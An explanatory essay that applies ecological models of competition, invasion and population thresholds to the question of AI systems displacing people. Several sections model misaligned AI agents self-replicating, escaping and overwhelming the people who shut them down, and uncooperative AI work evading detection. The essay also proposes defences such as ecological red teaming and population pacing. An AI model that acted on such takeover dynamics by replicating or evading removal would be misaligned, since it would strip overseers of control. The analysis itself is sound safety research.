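Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins asked in 1967 how similar competing species can be and still coexist, a question that became known as the problem of limiting similarity. They imagined species arranged along a single resource, such as seeds of increasing size. Each species eats mostly seeds near its preferred size, and its diet follows a bell curve of width w (one standard deviation). If two species' preferred sizes are a distance d apart, each has an effect on the other of

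α = exp(−d²/4w²).

This is below 1 at any distance above zero, so two equally able species can coexist however similar they are, as long as they are not identical.

Two species can together exclude a third placed halfway between them, even if it could coexist with either one alone. Each neighbour is d away from the middle species and 2d from the other neighbour, so the neighbours affect each other by only α⁴. If all three species have a capacity of 1, the two neighbours settle at 1/(1 + α⁴) each when the middle species is absent. The middle species can then increase from small numbers only if 2α is less than 1 + α⁴, which requires α to be below about 0.54 and d to be above about 1.56w. If the species are packed more closely than this, the middle one disappears. The exact figure depends on the assumptions of bell-shaped diets and equal capacities. Later theorists have treated the limit as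 gradual, with species coexisting in a narrower range of conditions as they become more similar.

The two neighbours together exclude the middle species because each competes with it for a different part of its diet and they barely compete with each other. Ecologists call the combined pressure of many such neighbours diffuse competition. The ecologist Eric Pianka suggested in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that a large overlap with a few competitors may be roughly equivalent to a smaller overlap with many.

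### One incumbent and many competitors

MacArthur and Levins's case extends to any number of competitors. Let H be the size of the incumbent's population and C₁ to Cₙ the sizes of n competing populations, all with a capacity of 1. Each competitor has an effect a on the incumbent, the incumbent has an effect h on each competitor, and the competitors have an effect b on one another. The incumbent's growth is then proportional to

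1 − H − a(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ)

and the growth of the first competitor to

1 − C₁ − hH − b(C₂ + … + Cₙ),

with the same pattern for the others. With AI, H could be the quantity of decisions that people still make, and each C the quantity made by one kind of AI system. H at zero would then mean that people had lost every role in the model. It would amount to a loss of human control only if those roles included the authority to take the others back.

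The derivation has three steps:

1. Suppose the competitors are in place and the incumbent is absent. If b is below 1, they all settle at the same size C, where growth stops: 1 − C − (n − 1)bC = 0. This gives C = 1/(1 + (n − 1)b).
2. A few members of the incumbent species try to return. Their growth is proportional to 1 − naC, because each of the n competitors holds them back by aC.
3. This is negative, and the incumbent stays out, if na > 1 + (n − 1)b.

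The left side of the last inequality is the competitors' combined effect on the incumbent, and the right side is how much they hold one another back. Rearranged, it becomes n(a − b) > 1 − b. If a is below 1, no competitor can exclude an incumbent of equal capacity alone. Several can do so together only if a exceeds b, meaning that they harm the incumbent more than they harm one another, and there are more than (1 − b)/(a − b) of them.

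Take a = h = 0.5, so that the incumbent and each competitor are evenly matched, and compare weak rivalry among the competitors (b = 0.2) with complete rivalry (b = 1). The populations settle as follows:

| Number of competitors | Incumbent, b = 0.2 | All competitors together, b = 0.2 | Incumbent, b = 1 | All competitors together, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
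| 3 | 0 | 2.14 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When rivalry among the competitors is weak, the third one excludes an incumbent that could have persisted indefinitely alongside any one or two of them. They need not arrive together, because each can grow from small numbers alongside the others and whatever remains of the incumbent. When rivalry is complete, the first competitor reduces the incumbent by a third, to 0.67, and later arrivals reduce it no further because they can grow only at the expense of the competitors already there.

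These numbers are illustrative and describe no real species or AI system, but they show that competitors can exclude an incumbent without coordinating. They also partly support the hope that rival AI systems will protect people, since strong rivalry between competitors for the same niche protects the incumbent here. However, the incumbent keeps only what the first competitor left it and does not recover the third it had already lost.

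The incumbent would survive every test against a single competitor. Safety tests of one AI system at a time could similarly miss the systems' combined effect.

*Exclusion and multiplicity for stable communities in Lotka-Volterra systems* (2021) shows that the same pattern can produce a very large number of stable outcomes when there are many groups of species whose members interact weakly with one another but strongly inhibit outsiders. Which group prevails then depends on the starting populations, and an excluded species cannot return just by arriving again in small numbers.

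### How strongly would AI systems compete with one another?

It is easier to compare a and b by considering particular resources. AI agents that all compete for computing power in the same data centres resemble the case of complete rivalry. Systems that trade shares, screen loans and select job applicants seldom compete with one another for the same resource, but each takes a role from people. An incumbent that fills many roles, and depends on holding most of them, is vulnerable to specialists that each take one.

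Shared training makes AI systems more likely to misbehave in similar ways, but how much they compete with one another depends on how they are deployed. A thousand copies of one model competing for the same contracts may displace people from little more work than a single copy would, if it could grow to meet the same demand. If the same copies were spread over a thousand occupations, they would compete little with one another, so b would be low.

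Coordination could still help the competitors. If they agreed to divide a market among themselves, b would fall, perhaps far enough for them to exclude an incumbent that had survived because of their rivalry. But b can also be low without an agreement, as it is for MacArthur and Levins's seed-eaters, which eat different seeds.

Assuming equal capacities also overstates the incumbent's chances. Suppose it has a capacity k below 1, perhaps because people cost more than machines for the same work. The condition for keeping it out becomes na > k(1 + (n − 1)b). With a and b both at 0.5, a single competitor cannot exclude an incumbent whose capacity is 0.95, but twenty can. Bastolla, Lässig and colleagues (2018), in *Biodiversity in model ecosystems, I*, derive a general version for communities in which every pair of species has the same overlap. They compare each species' growth rate without competitors,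 suitably rescaled, with the community's average. At an overlap of 0.5, a species can survive with a rate up to a third below that average if there are two species in all, about 9% below if there are ten and about 1% below if there are a hundred. Many competitors can therefore exclude a slightly less efficient incumbent even when a does not exceed b.

Several weak incumbents can also jointly exclude a newcomer, since the same equations apply to both. People and the institutions they run are themselves a varied community. If courts, banks, unions and licensing boards each obstruct an AI system a little, and seldom obstruct one another, together they may keep out a system that none of them could stop alone. *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities* reports Lotka–Volterra simulations in which a newcomer's chance of getting in fell as the species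 competed more strongly and as the pool of species grew. Communities whose populations kept fluctuating were easier to invade than stable ones under the same conditions.

### What a simple model with many competitors can miss

The worked example is easy to solve because all its competitors are alike. Strobeck (1973), in *N Species Competition*, showed that coexistence among more than two species can also depend on their growth rates, which do not affect the two-species conditions. *The Effect of Intra- and Interspecific Competition on Coexistence in Multispecies Communities* (2016) adds that one has to know how the strengths of competition vary and which species compete with which. An average value of b could mislead if a few AI systems competed strongly with one another and the rest did not compete. Barabás, D’Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson’s coexistence theory*, judge that Chesson's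 theory usually does not extend to communities with many species or complex dynamics.

The equations also leave out chance. In them, an incumbent at 0.29 stays there forever, but a real population of that size can die out in a run of bad years. *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion in a population* (2019) adds chance to the model of two species that would otherwise coexist, and calculates how the average time until one dies out depends on their niche overlap.

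These complications could change how many competitors it takes to exclude the incumbent, or make the outcome hard to predict. The larger differences between people and a resident plant are that people can respond, their competitors depend on them, and they control how many competitors arrive.

### An incumbent that responds

The worked example keeps h fixed, but people who are losing roles to AI systems can pass laws and shut systems down. Much depends on the form of their response. Suppose people shut down AI systems at a rate that depends on the position they still hold, so that each competitor's growth falls by an extra qH. Adding this to the existing hH term raises the incumbent's effect on each competitor from h to h + q.

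With two competitors, a moderate response that raises the incumbent's effect from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts H from 0.29 to 0.67. With three competitors, the same response slows the decline, but H still ends at zero because neither h nor q appears in the condition for keeping the incumbent out. They are absent because an incumbent that has lost its position can no longer remove competitors.

If the response is strong enough that h + q exceeds 1, newcomers in small numbers cannot grow while the incumbent is at full strength, which gives the incumbent a first-arrival advantage. When h + q = 1.2 and five competitors grow as fast as the incumbent, any that arrive one at a time in small numbers die out before the next appears. If all five arrive together, each at more than about 0.29 of its capacity, they permanently exclude the incumbent. Timing now matters, as it did in Carlsmith's case of systems that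 go rogue separately. A joint plan could make the five arrive together, but so could a shared flaw in training or a popular product launch.

Removal that does not depend on the incumbent's current position can let the incumbent return even from near zero. Suppose an inspectorate with secure funding, or a set of faithful AI systems, keeps shutting down competitors at a steady rate m, measured as a fraction of their maximum growth rate. The competitors then settle at a lower level, and the incumbent can return if na(1 − m) < 1 + (n − 1)b. In the example with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, m has to exceed about 7% against three competitors and 44% against ten, and 60% is enough against any number. It would be difficult for people to build a means of removal that keeps working after they have lost most of their other roles.

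### Competitors that depend on the incumbent

Unlike weeds, which do better when the plants around them die, many AI systems would do worse without people, who run the power stations, replace the chips and repair what breaks. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models two populations linked in this way. Some AI systems in the model spend part of their resources on helping people, which the paper calls aligned behaviour, while others spend everything on copying themselves. Systems of the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can strike all of them, and people then choose which ones to restore. If people mostly restore the systems that helped them, natural selection can favour helpful systems even if no AI system reasons about human welfare or decides to cooperate.

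If AI systems cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population also weakens them. Each failure then reduces their numbers and the harm they do. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, this prevents AI from driving the human population to zero, even when selection favours less helpful behaviour than people need to thrive. The protection disappears once AI systems can recover and grow without people. In that case, a smaller human population can restore fewer systems, so the systems gain less by helping, which can speed up the human decline.

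Lo and Zhao find other ways the arrangement can fail. A growing AI population spreads limited human help over more systems, which shrinks the reward for being helpful. Telling helpful systems from selfish ones takes effort, but everybody shares the benefit, so people who make the effort may be at a disadvantage to those who don't. If people choose too inaccurately, selection does not favour any helpful behaviour, even among systems that cannot restore themselves.

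This model describes the relationship between people and AI better than plain competition does, but it measures human success by population size. AI systems that depend on people might keep many of them alive and working in power stations while giving them no say in how society is run. The dependence protects human control only if people can credibly threaten to withdraw their help, which may be hard for a million separate operators who each profit from keeping a system running.

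### Control over supply

In the Lotka–Volterra equations, competitors grow by reproducing, but the growth rate r of most AI systems depends partly on what companies choose to pay for. People could also limit n, the number of kinds of system they admit to a role. In the worked example, an incumbent that admits two competitors and refuses the third keeps 0.29 of its capacity instead of nothing.

To use this power, people would have to notice that the third competitor is different from the first two, although it does no more direct harm than they did, and agree to refuse it. The company that offers it gains a customer, while everyone who holds the incumbent's role bears the loss. The equations also assume that even a tiny population of competitors grows whenever it has room, but some populations have to pass a threshold before they can grow.

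## Models of establishment and takeoff: numbers introduced and population thresholds

Most introduced populations start small and die out. The competition equations do not show how many arrivals a population needs to survive, so ecologists use other models for this.

### Independent arrivals

Suppose each arriving individual has a probability p of founding a population that lasts, and that the arrivals neither help nor hinder one another. One arrival fails with probability 1 − p, and all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

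1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Leung, Drake and Lodge (2004), in *Predicting invasions*, built a model of establishment on this formula, and the National Academies' *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk* explains how it applies to organisms that ships release in ballast water. Large numbers of arrivals can make establishment likely even when no arrival helps another. If p is 0.01, a single arrival nearly always fails, but the chance of at least one success is 63% with 100 arrivals and 95% with 300.

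The value of p is usually well below 1 even in a good habitat, because a lone individual may die before it reproduces. In the simplest model, individuals reproduce at rate b and die at a lower rate d. Each individual's line eventually dies out with probability d/b, so p is 1 − d/b. If b is only 1% higher than d, p is about 0.01. If d is higher than b, p is zero, and no number of arrivals will found a lasting population. But if p is above zero and independent arrivals never stop, one of them is certain to succeed eventually. Haccou and Serra (2021), in *Establishment versus population growth in spatio-temporally varying environments*, therefore measure the chance of success in each generation, given that no earlier attempt has succeeded.

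The formula overstates the effect of numbers when arrivals succeed or fail together. Suppose each arrival has a 2% chance in half of all places and no chance in the other half. The average chance is still 1%, but 300 arrivals in one randomly chosen place now succeed only 50% of the time, because extra arrivals don't help in an unsuitable place. Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues (2014) showed in *Quantifying invasion risk* that such differences between places disproportionately lower the success of large introductions. They expect this to affect most real data on the subject.

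Copies of one AI model probably depart from the formula in the same way. A defence that stops one of a thousand copies is likely to stop the rest, whereas defenders facing a thousand agents of twenty different kinds have twenty problems to solve. Ecologists call the number of individuals introduced propagule pressure and the number of species introduced colonization pressure. A company that deploys a million copies of one model creates high propagule pressure but very little colonization pressure.

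### Allee effects, and one large introduction or many small ones

Individuals in a small population may also do worse because there are few of them. Plants in a small patch, for example, attract fewer pollinators. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. A weak Allee effect slows the growth of a small population, while a strong one creates a threshold below which the population shrinks and above which it grows.

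Leung and colleagues represent Allee effects by adding an exponent c to the establishment formula, which becomes

1 − exp(−αnᶜ).

When c is 1 and α is −ln(1 − p), this is the earlier formula. When c is above 1, the curve is S-shaped, so the chance of success stays low for small introductions and then rises steeply. The table compares the two cases, with α chosen so that both give a 63% chance of success for 100 arrivals.

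| Number introduced together | No Allee effect (c = 1) | Allee effect (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 87% | 98% |

Without an Allee effect, 100 individuals have the same chance of establishing a population whether they arrive together or in groups of ten at ten equally good sites. With an Allee effect of c = 2, a single group of 100 has a 63% chance of success, while the chance that at least one of the ten smaller groups succeeds is about 10%.

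Changing conditions instead favour several small introductions over one large one. Suppose there is no Allee effect, each individual's chance p of founding a population is 0.01 in good years, and half of all years are so bad that every new arrival dies. Three hundred individuals that arrive in one year have a 48% chance of founding a population. If 30 arrive in each of ten years, the chance is 75%, because a single bad year can no longer kill them all. *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions* gives the general rule that larger introductions mainly protect against accidents to individuals, while more numerous introductions mainly protect against bad conditions that affect all individuals at once.

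Models disagree on whether many small introductions or one large one is more likely to establish a population. *Parsing propagule pressure* (Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues, 2018) describes simulations in which many small introductions did better until the modellers added an Allee effect, which reversed the result. In separate simulations of introduced birds, one large release always did best, even when conditions fluctuated wildly. Bad years may also come in runs, causing several attempts in a row to fail. Haccou and Serra found that such runs reduce the chance of establishment if they affect every site at once, but can increase it if bad years occur independently at each site.

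### Thresholds without cooperation

Individuals that don't cooperate can still have a population threshold, succeeding together where they would fail alone. Cooperative hunting can cause this kind of Allee effect, but *Pushed beyond the brink* (Roth and Schreiber, 2014) lists another common cause, predator saturation. A predator can eat only so much, so each prey individual is safer in a larger population, even if the prey do nothing to protect one another. The paper cites a field study of oaks in which insects destroyed as many as 90% of the acorns when the crop was small and as few as 30% when it was large.

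The National Academies describe a study in which John Drake and Andrew Kramer measured how quickly water fleas reproduced and how quickly midge larvae ate them, then used the results in a simulation. Without predators, the chance of establishment rose steeply from the first few fleas introduced. With predators, it followed the S-shaped curve of an Allee effect, caused entirely by the larvae's limited appetite.

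A limit on how quickly people can shut down AI agents can create a population threshold. Suppose unauthorized agents would increase by 10% a week if left alone, and a security team can remove at most 20 a week. The threshold is then 200 agents, where weekly growth equals removals. A population of 100 adds 10 and loses 20, so it soon disappears, while a population of 300 adds 30 and loses 20, so it grows faster each week. The team can handle a few escapes a month, but a flaw shared by many copies of a model could release 300 agents in the same week and overwhelm the team, even if every agent acts alone.

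Chance can also carry a population across such a threshold in either direction, so the threshold does not strictly separate populations that persist from those that die out. Roth and Schreiber simulated a species whose females have trouble finding mates when numbers are low, running the model 10,000 times from each starting density. Populations that started at low densities were more likely to persist when conditions varied more from year to year, because a few good years could lift them past the threshold. When crowding also limited growth, however, large fluctuations could push even a well-established population back below the threshold, and it then died out.

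### Crawley and Tanaka's model of AI agents

In October 2026 Crawley and Tanaka published a model of when a population of misaligned AI agents would grow through its own efforts. The agents repeatedly try to add further active agents to the population, while others drop out because people shut them down, their budgets run out or they lose access to computers. The model uses these symbols, two of which (q and κ) had other meanings in the competition models:

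- N is the number of active agents, and dN/dt is how fast that number changes.
- τ (tau) is the average time that an attempt to add agents takes.
- q is the probability that an attempt by one agent working alone succeeds.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of agents that a success adds, for each agent that took part.
- μ (mu) is the fraction of agents that drop out during one interval of length τ.

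If the agents work independently, N of them make N attempts in each interval. These add κqN agents on average, while μN drop out, so

τ × dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

The population grows on average if q is above μ/κ and shrinks if q is below it. If each success adds one agent and a fifth of the agents drop out in each interval, the break-even probability is 0.20. On average, a million agents with a success rate of 0.19 would then decline, while ten with a rate of 0.21 would multiply. The threshold applies to each agent's success rate and doesn't depend on the population size N, which scales additions and losses equally.

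This holds for averages, which are all that Crawley and Tanaka calculate, but a small population can still die out by chance. If agents appear and disappear one at a time, the earlier rule for a single line of descent implies that ten agents with a success rate of 0.21 have about a 61% chance of eventually dying out, while a hundred have less than a 1% chance. The starting number therefore still matters for independent agents, but only once each agent is capable enough.

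Now suppose the agents collaborate. All N of them make one joint attempt in each interval, sharing out the work and pooling what they find. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success lets every member add κ agents on average, so

τ × dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ).

The break-even probability, p_crit, is still μ/κ, but the success rate now depends on how many agents take part. To find out how, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps, most of which lead nowhere:

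1. Searching one level deeper multiplies the work by B, the average number of branches at each point.
2. Each small increase in depth turns a constant fraction of the remaining failures into successes.
3. The agents' combined work is proportional to N, because they explore different branches.

Together these give

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β).

Here N_ref is the size of a group that someone has tested and p_ref is that group's success rate. The exponent β (beta), which Crawley and Tanaka call the collaboration gain, is the rate at which extra depth removes failures, divided by the natural logarithm of B. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the remaining probability of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to the break-even probability gives the critical population:

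N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β).

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, the break-even rate is 20% and the collaboration gain is 0.035. With a gain this small, doubling the group to 32 raises its success rate only to about 12%. To break even, the group must cut its failure rate from 90% to 80%, which requires it to be (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 28.9, times as large. The threshold is therefore about 463 agents, so a population of 400 shrinks while one of 500 grows, even with the same kind of agent. Doubling the collaboration gain to 0.07 lowers the threshold to about 86.

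The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they are in the example.

| Change to the example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Collaboration gain doubled, to 0.07 | 86 |
| Collaboration gain halved, to 0.0175 | 13,400 |
| Success rate of 16 agents raised from 10% to 15% | 90 |
| Break-even rate raised from 20% to 25% | 2,930 |

Defenders could bring about the change in the last row by removing agents a quarter faster. This would help them by making the critical population more than six times as large.

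### Does takeoff require collaboration?

If the formula also holds for a single agent, an agent working alone in the example succeeds less than 1% of the time, far below the 20% it would need to multiply. Collaboration can therefore make up for a large shortfall in individual capability. But agents that each succeed more than 20% of the time would multiply without collaborating, so whether uncoordinated agents could take off depends on how capable a single agent becomes and how quickly people remove it.

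Crawley and Tanaka conclude that independent agents have no critical population, but this follows partly from their assumption that a population loses the same fraction of its agents whatever its size. If the number of agents removed levels off as the population grows, as it did for the security team that could remove only 20 agents a week, a large population loses a smaller fraction than a small one, and independent agents do have a critical population.

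Uncoordinated agents could also have a threshold if one agent's success happened to benefit the others, even without an agreement to share the benefit. Suppose each agent tries separately, with the example's single-agent success rate of about 0.8%, and any success lets every agent add more agents. The chance that at least one succeeds follows the establishment formula, 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, and passes 20% at 27 agents. That is far fewer than 463 because the formula assumes that agents fail independently, whereas a collaboration gain of 0.035 implies that larger groups mostly fail at the same things as smaller ones. For agents that are similar to one another, the true figure would probably be higher than 27.

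### Testing the assumptions

The model's most important assumption may be that a joint success adds agents in proportion to the group's size. Crawley and Tanaka justify this by imagining a shared barrier that, once opened, lets every member add agents at once. If a success instead added the same number of agents regardless of group size, larger groups would gain less per member, because the success rate in the example rises much more slowly than N. There would then be no threshold beyond the first few agents, and the population would level off or die out.

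Constant κ also means that computing power and other resources never run short. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge this and suggest letting κ vary with N where resources are scarce. In biological populations, crowding eventually slows growth. In the plant model of *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success*, raising the number of arrivals to 100 a year did not further increase successful invasions. Scarcity would limit the size of an AI population, but it would prevent takeoff only if it set in below the critical size. The fraction that drops out could also rise or fall as the population grows, because a large population is easier to notice but may be too large for people to remove.

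Larger groups may also work less efficiently. Crawley and Tanaka tried three variations on their example:

- If agents duplicate some of one another's work, so that useful work grows as N to the power 0.72, the threshold rises from 463 to about 1,714.
- If useful work levels off, on a scale of about 1,500 agents, because everything has to pass through one bottleneck, the threshold is about 550. With a collaboration gain below about 0.026, no population of any size would grow.
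- If agents increasingly get in one another's way, so that useful work peaks at 1,500 agents and then falls, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow. Larger ones shrink back.

The biggest gap is that nobody has published data showing how success at adding agents changes with the number of agents. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for groups of one, four and sixteen agents on a software security benchmark, and found collaboration gains between 0.025 and 0.069. In the worked example, these gains would give thresholds from about 1,780 down to 88. Each fit rests on three data points, and the benchmark did not test whether agents could add others. Crawley and Tanaka also cite an experiment in which success at reproducing software rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. This makes the general shape of their curve more plausible but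 does not show where it would cross the break-even rate. They present the model as a framework for experiments and do not estimate how close any existing population is to takeoff.

### Population pacing and ecological red teaming

Crawley and Tanaka conclude that tests on small populations can mislead, whatever the exact figure. In their example, a laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a population that could not sustain itself and might conclude that the model was safe, although 500 of the same agents would take off. They point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, while its published multi-agent results on security tasks include no more than 16 agents.

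They therefore propose ecological red teaming. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, and this version would test whether a population of agents could grow. In a controlled environment, developers would measure how the success rate changes with the number of agents (p(N)), how many more agents the captured resources could support (κ), and how fast people shut down unauthorized agents (μ). The second proposal, population pacing, is to increase the number of deployed agents in steps, measuring at each step and staying below the estimated threshold. Developers would have to repeat the estimate for every new generation of models, since more capable agents have a lower threshold.

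Pacing depends on an accurate estimate of the threshold. When the collaboration gain is small, a slight error in estimating it moves the threshold by thousands of agents, so a developer would need a wide safety margin. Separate limits for each company would also be inadequate if agents from different companies pooled their work, because together they could pass a threshold that none had reached alone. Pacing offers much less protection against agents that can each multiply independently, because no population size is safe. A smaller deployment only makes it more likely that they die out by chance or that people can remove them all.

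### A growing population need not displace anyone

The equations in Crawley and Tanaka's model don't include an incumbent. An AI population could pass its threshold and spread through idle computers while people went on running the courts, banks and power stations. Takeoff would give the population the numbers to compete for the roles that people depend on, but people might still keep it out of those roles.

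Displacement does not require takeoff either. Suppose an AI population would shrink by 10% per interval on its own, but companies or accidents add 1,000 agents each interval. The population settles at 10,000 agents, where the 10% loss equals the 1,000 arrivals. Haccou and Serra similarly warn that the same conditions can affect establishment, growth and abundance differently.

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* applies the idea of continuous supply to the AI labour that builds new AI. The model divides this labour into cooperative work, which helps people oversee later systems, and uncooperative work, which makes those systems harder to oversee and tends to reproduce itself in them. Uncooperative work starts at 5% of the total and has no advantage in reproducing itself, but cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems at a constant rate, which EleutherAI calls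 leakage. People and cooperative systems find and correct some of the uncooperative work, while uncooperative systems develop ways to avoid detection.

With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. The model does not assume that uncooperative systems act as a team. Halving the leakage lowers the share to just under 10%, the level above which EleutherAI considers the risk high. The share mostly rises smoothly in these results, with no moment of takeoff.

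The 25% figure is fragile because EleutherAI treats all the misbehaviour developers now measure as if it reproduced itself in later systems, while acknowledging that this is not true today. If only a fraction does, the uncooperative share stays small. The model is also least reliable once that share exceeds 10%, because developers might then divert resources to safety, or cooperative systems might no longer have the capacity to suppress the rest. Even at 25%, uncooperative systems would supply only a minority of the labour in one activity, building AI, which people could halt if they kept the authority to do so.

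## Experiments and field studies of displacement

Equations can show when competitors would exclude an incumbent, but laboratory and field evidence is needed to show whether introduced species displace residents in practice. The main difficulty is telling whether the newcomer caused the residents' decline. An introduced plant, for example, may arrive along with farming, livestock and the suppression of natural fires, any of which could harm resident plants on its own. Ecologists therefore remove the newcomer to see whether the residents recover, rear the two together under controlled conditions, or track the edge of the newcomer's range as it advances.

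### Argentine ants

The Argentine ant, native to South America, has displaced native ants in Mediterranean and subtropical climates around the world. Ecologists followed its advance through a 450-hectare reserve in northern California in 1993 and 1994. Along the boundary, Argentine and native ants each made it harder for the other to get food, but the Argentine ants found bait more reliably, brought more workers to it and foraged for longer. The two often fought when they met at a bait, and the native ants lost the bait in 60% of these encounters. In the year to May 1994, the Argentine ants' range grew by 12 hectares, and the native species' range shrank correspondingly. Some native ants persisted near the boundary, but most eventually disappeared from invaded areas.

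Winning 60% of encounters is a modest advantage, but the Argentine ants also ate the winged queens that would have founded new native colonies, so the native species could not replace colonies that died. Contests over bait may exaggerate the importance of competition, because bait is richer and more concentrated than most natural food. However, the native species' retreat suggests that their losses extended beyond the baits.

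Argentine ants displace other ants mainly by outnumbering them, since their workers are smaller than those of many species they displace. Holway, Suarez and Case (1998), in *Loss of Intraspecific Aggression in the Success of a Widespread Invasive Social Insect*, tested whether a lack of fighting between nests helps explain those numbers. In Argentina, ants from nests less than 100 metres apart fight one another, whereas in southern California even ants from nests more than 100 kilometres apart rarely do. The researchers collected ants from six Californian sites, including one whose ants fought those from the others, and set up 44 laboratory colonies, each with three queens and 500 workers. They connected the colonies in pairs through a shared feeding area.

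Pairs of ant nests that did not fight lost fewer workers, collected food faster and ended up with more than three times as much brood and about twice as many workers as pairs that fought. In 10 of the 15 peaceful pairings, queens from both nests moved in together. Ants from one site, Temecula, were in five of the six fighting combinations and in none of the peaceful combinations that paired different sites. Some of the difference could therefore come from that site's ants, although the higher death rate in the fighting pairs suggests that fighting itself caused much of the harm.

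Invaders that do not fight each other also do more harm to their competitors. Holway and Suarez (2004), in *Colony-structure variation and interspecific competitive ability in the invasive Argentine ant*, reared colonies of another ant species, *Forelius mccooki*, with pairs of Argentine ant colonies. The *Forelius* colonies produced fewer eggs when the two Argentine colonies did not fight each other. The competition equations predict this effect when a species' competitors limit one another less.

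These experiments are good evidence that cooperation can make an invader much better at displacing residents. The ants do not need an agreement to stop fighting. Ants from different nests may be too closely related to treat one another as strangers, or they may have lost the ability to recognize strangers. But workers and queens also move between nests, and colonies merge, so the ants do more than tolerate one another. Each nest is already a cooperating group, so experiments on Argentine ants cannot show what individuals would achieve if each looked after itself.

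Some other ant species can compete with Argentine ants. *Mutual avoidance at resources by the native winter ant* (Madrzyk, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the native winter ant has resisted and sometimes displaced Argentine ants in northern California. *An experimental study of competition between fire ants and Argentine ants* describes how Argentine ants in South America live among many other ant species and often coexist with fire ants, another aggressive competitor.

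### Grey squirrels, red squirrels and a virus

Squirrels are a better test of displacement without cooperation, because they do not forage as a group. Grey squirrels, introduced to Britain from North America, have replaced the native red squirrel in most of England and Wales and in parts of Scotland and Ireland. The two species compete for food and habitat, and many grey squirrels also carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely makes them ill but usually kills red squirrels.

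Tompkins, White and Boots (2003), in *Ecological replacement of native red squirrels by invasive greys driven by disease*, noted that few people had considered squirrelpox virus a major cause of the red squirrel's decline, mainly because diseased animals were rarely seen. They built a model that combined competition for resources with infection. As the University of Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt University explain in *Mathematical modelling drives conservation efforts and policy to prevent squirrelpox spread*, the virus sped up the replacement in the model even though few animals were infected at any one time. Infected red squirrels soon die, so a survey can find few sick animals even during a severe epidemic.

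Models that included only competition could not explain the speed or pattern of the red squirrel's disappearance from the English county of Norfolk. *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus* cites an estimate that grey squirrels replace red squirrels up to 25 times faster when they carry the virus. That estimate may be somewhat too high, because models of the disease have generally assumed that every exposed red squirrel dies.

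*European red squirrel population dynamics driven by squirrelpox* (Chantrey, Dale and colleagues, 2014) describes a squirrelpox outbreak on the Merseyside coast in north-west England. Between 2003 and 2012, volunteers counted squirrels 1,286 times along 25 fixed routes, and the researchers examined 448 dead red squirrels. The red squirrel population was fairly stable until autumn 2007, then fell 87% by March 2009. Confirmed infections among the dead rose from about 6 a year before the decline to about 74 a year during it, then fell to 3 a year. The researchers estimated that about 8% of exposed red squirrels survived.

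The number of grey squirrels had no detectable effect on how fast the red population grew or shrank. However, conservationists were killing grey squirrels in the area, and most counts found none, so the result is little evidence about competition where grey squirrels are common. Competition can reduce red squirrel numbers without the virus, which is absent from mainland Europe. *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks* attributes declines there to competition for resources, although in Italy grey squirrels also pass on a parasitic worm that shortens red squirrels' lives. According to *Infection dynamics in ecosystems* (2021), when the virus and predators are both absent, the winner depends on how well the habitat suits each species, and the two can coexist in some habitats.

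Ecologists use the term apparent competition for harm that one species does to another through a shared disease or predator. It can happen even if the two species don't eat the same food and members of the harmful species don't cooperate. Each grey squirrel that carries the squirrelpox virus adds to the danger for red squirrels just by living near them.

### Do invasive plants cause the decline of native ones?

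In the oak meadows of south-western Canada and the north-western United States, introduced species make up 80–90% of the plant material by weight. They may have outcompeted the native plants, but people have also destroyed all but 1–5% of the original habitat and suppressed the fires that once swept through it. In *Are invasive species the drivers or passengers of change in degraded ecosystems?*, MacDougall and Turkington (2005) tested two explanations. The invaders could be drivers, which cause the native plants' decline, or passengers, which fill space that native plants have lost for other reasons. Removing the invaders should bring the native plants back if they are drivers, but make little difference if they are passengers.

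For three years, MacDougall and Turkington mowed some plots and weeded others to suppress or remove two dominant introduced grasses, Kentucky bluegrass and orchard grass, which had covered roughly 50–80% of the ground. *Are invasive species the drivers of ecological change?* (Didham, Tylianakis and colleagues, 2005) describes the results. Some native wildflowers already there grew to fill part of the gap, but few new perennial plants appeared. Almost half of the resident species showed no change or declined, and native plants did not regain dominance. This mostly supports the passenger explanation.

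MacDougall and Turkington then added native seeds. Some seedlings survived even under heavy grass, but significantly more survived where the grasses were gone, so both a shortage of seed and competition were holding the native plants back. Didham and colleagues accordingly treat drivers and passengers as the two ends of a range. Their example of an intermediate case is an introduced gecko in Hawaii that outcompetes a native one for insects, but only where people have changed the habitat in ways that make the insects gather in clumps.

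A removal experiment can also miss harm that an invader did earlier. If the grasses had exhausted the native plants' seed supply decades ago, weeding out the grasses would give the same disappointing result as if they had done no harm. Three years may also be too short for slow-growing plants to return.

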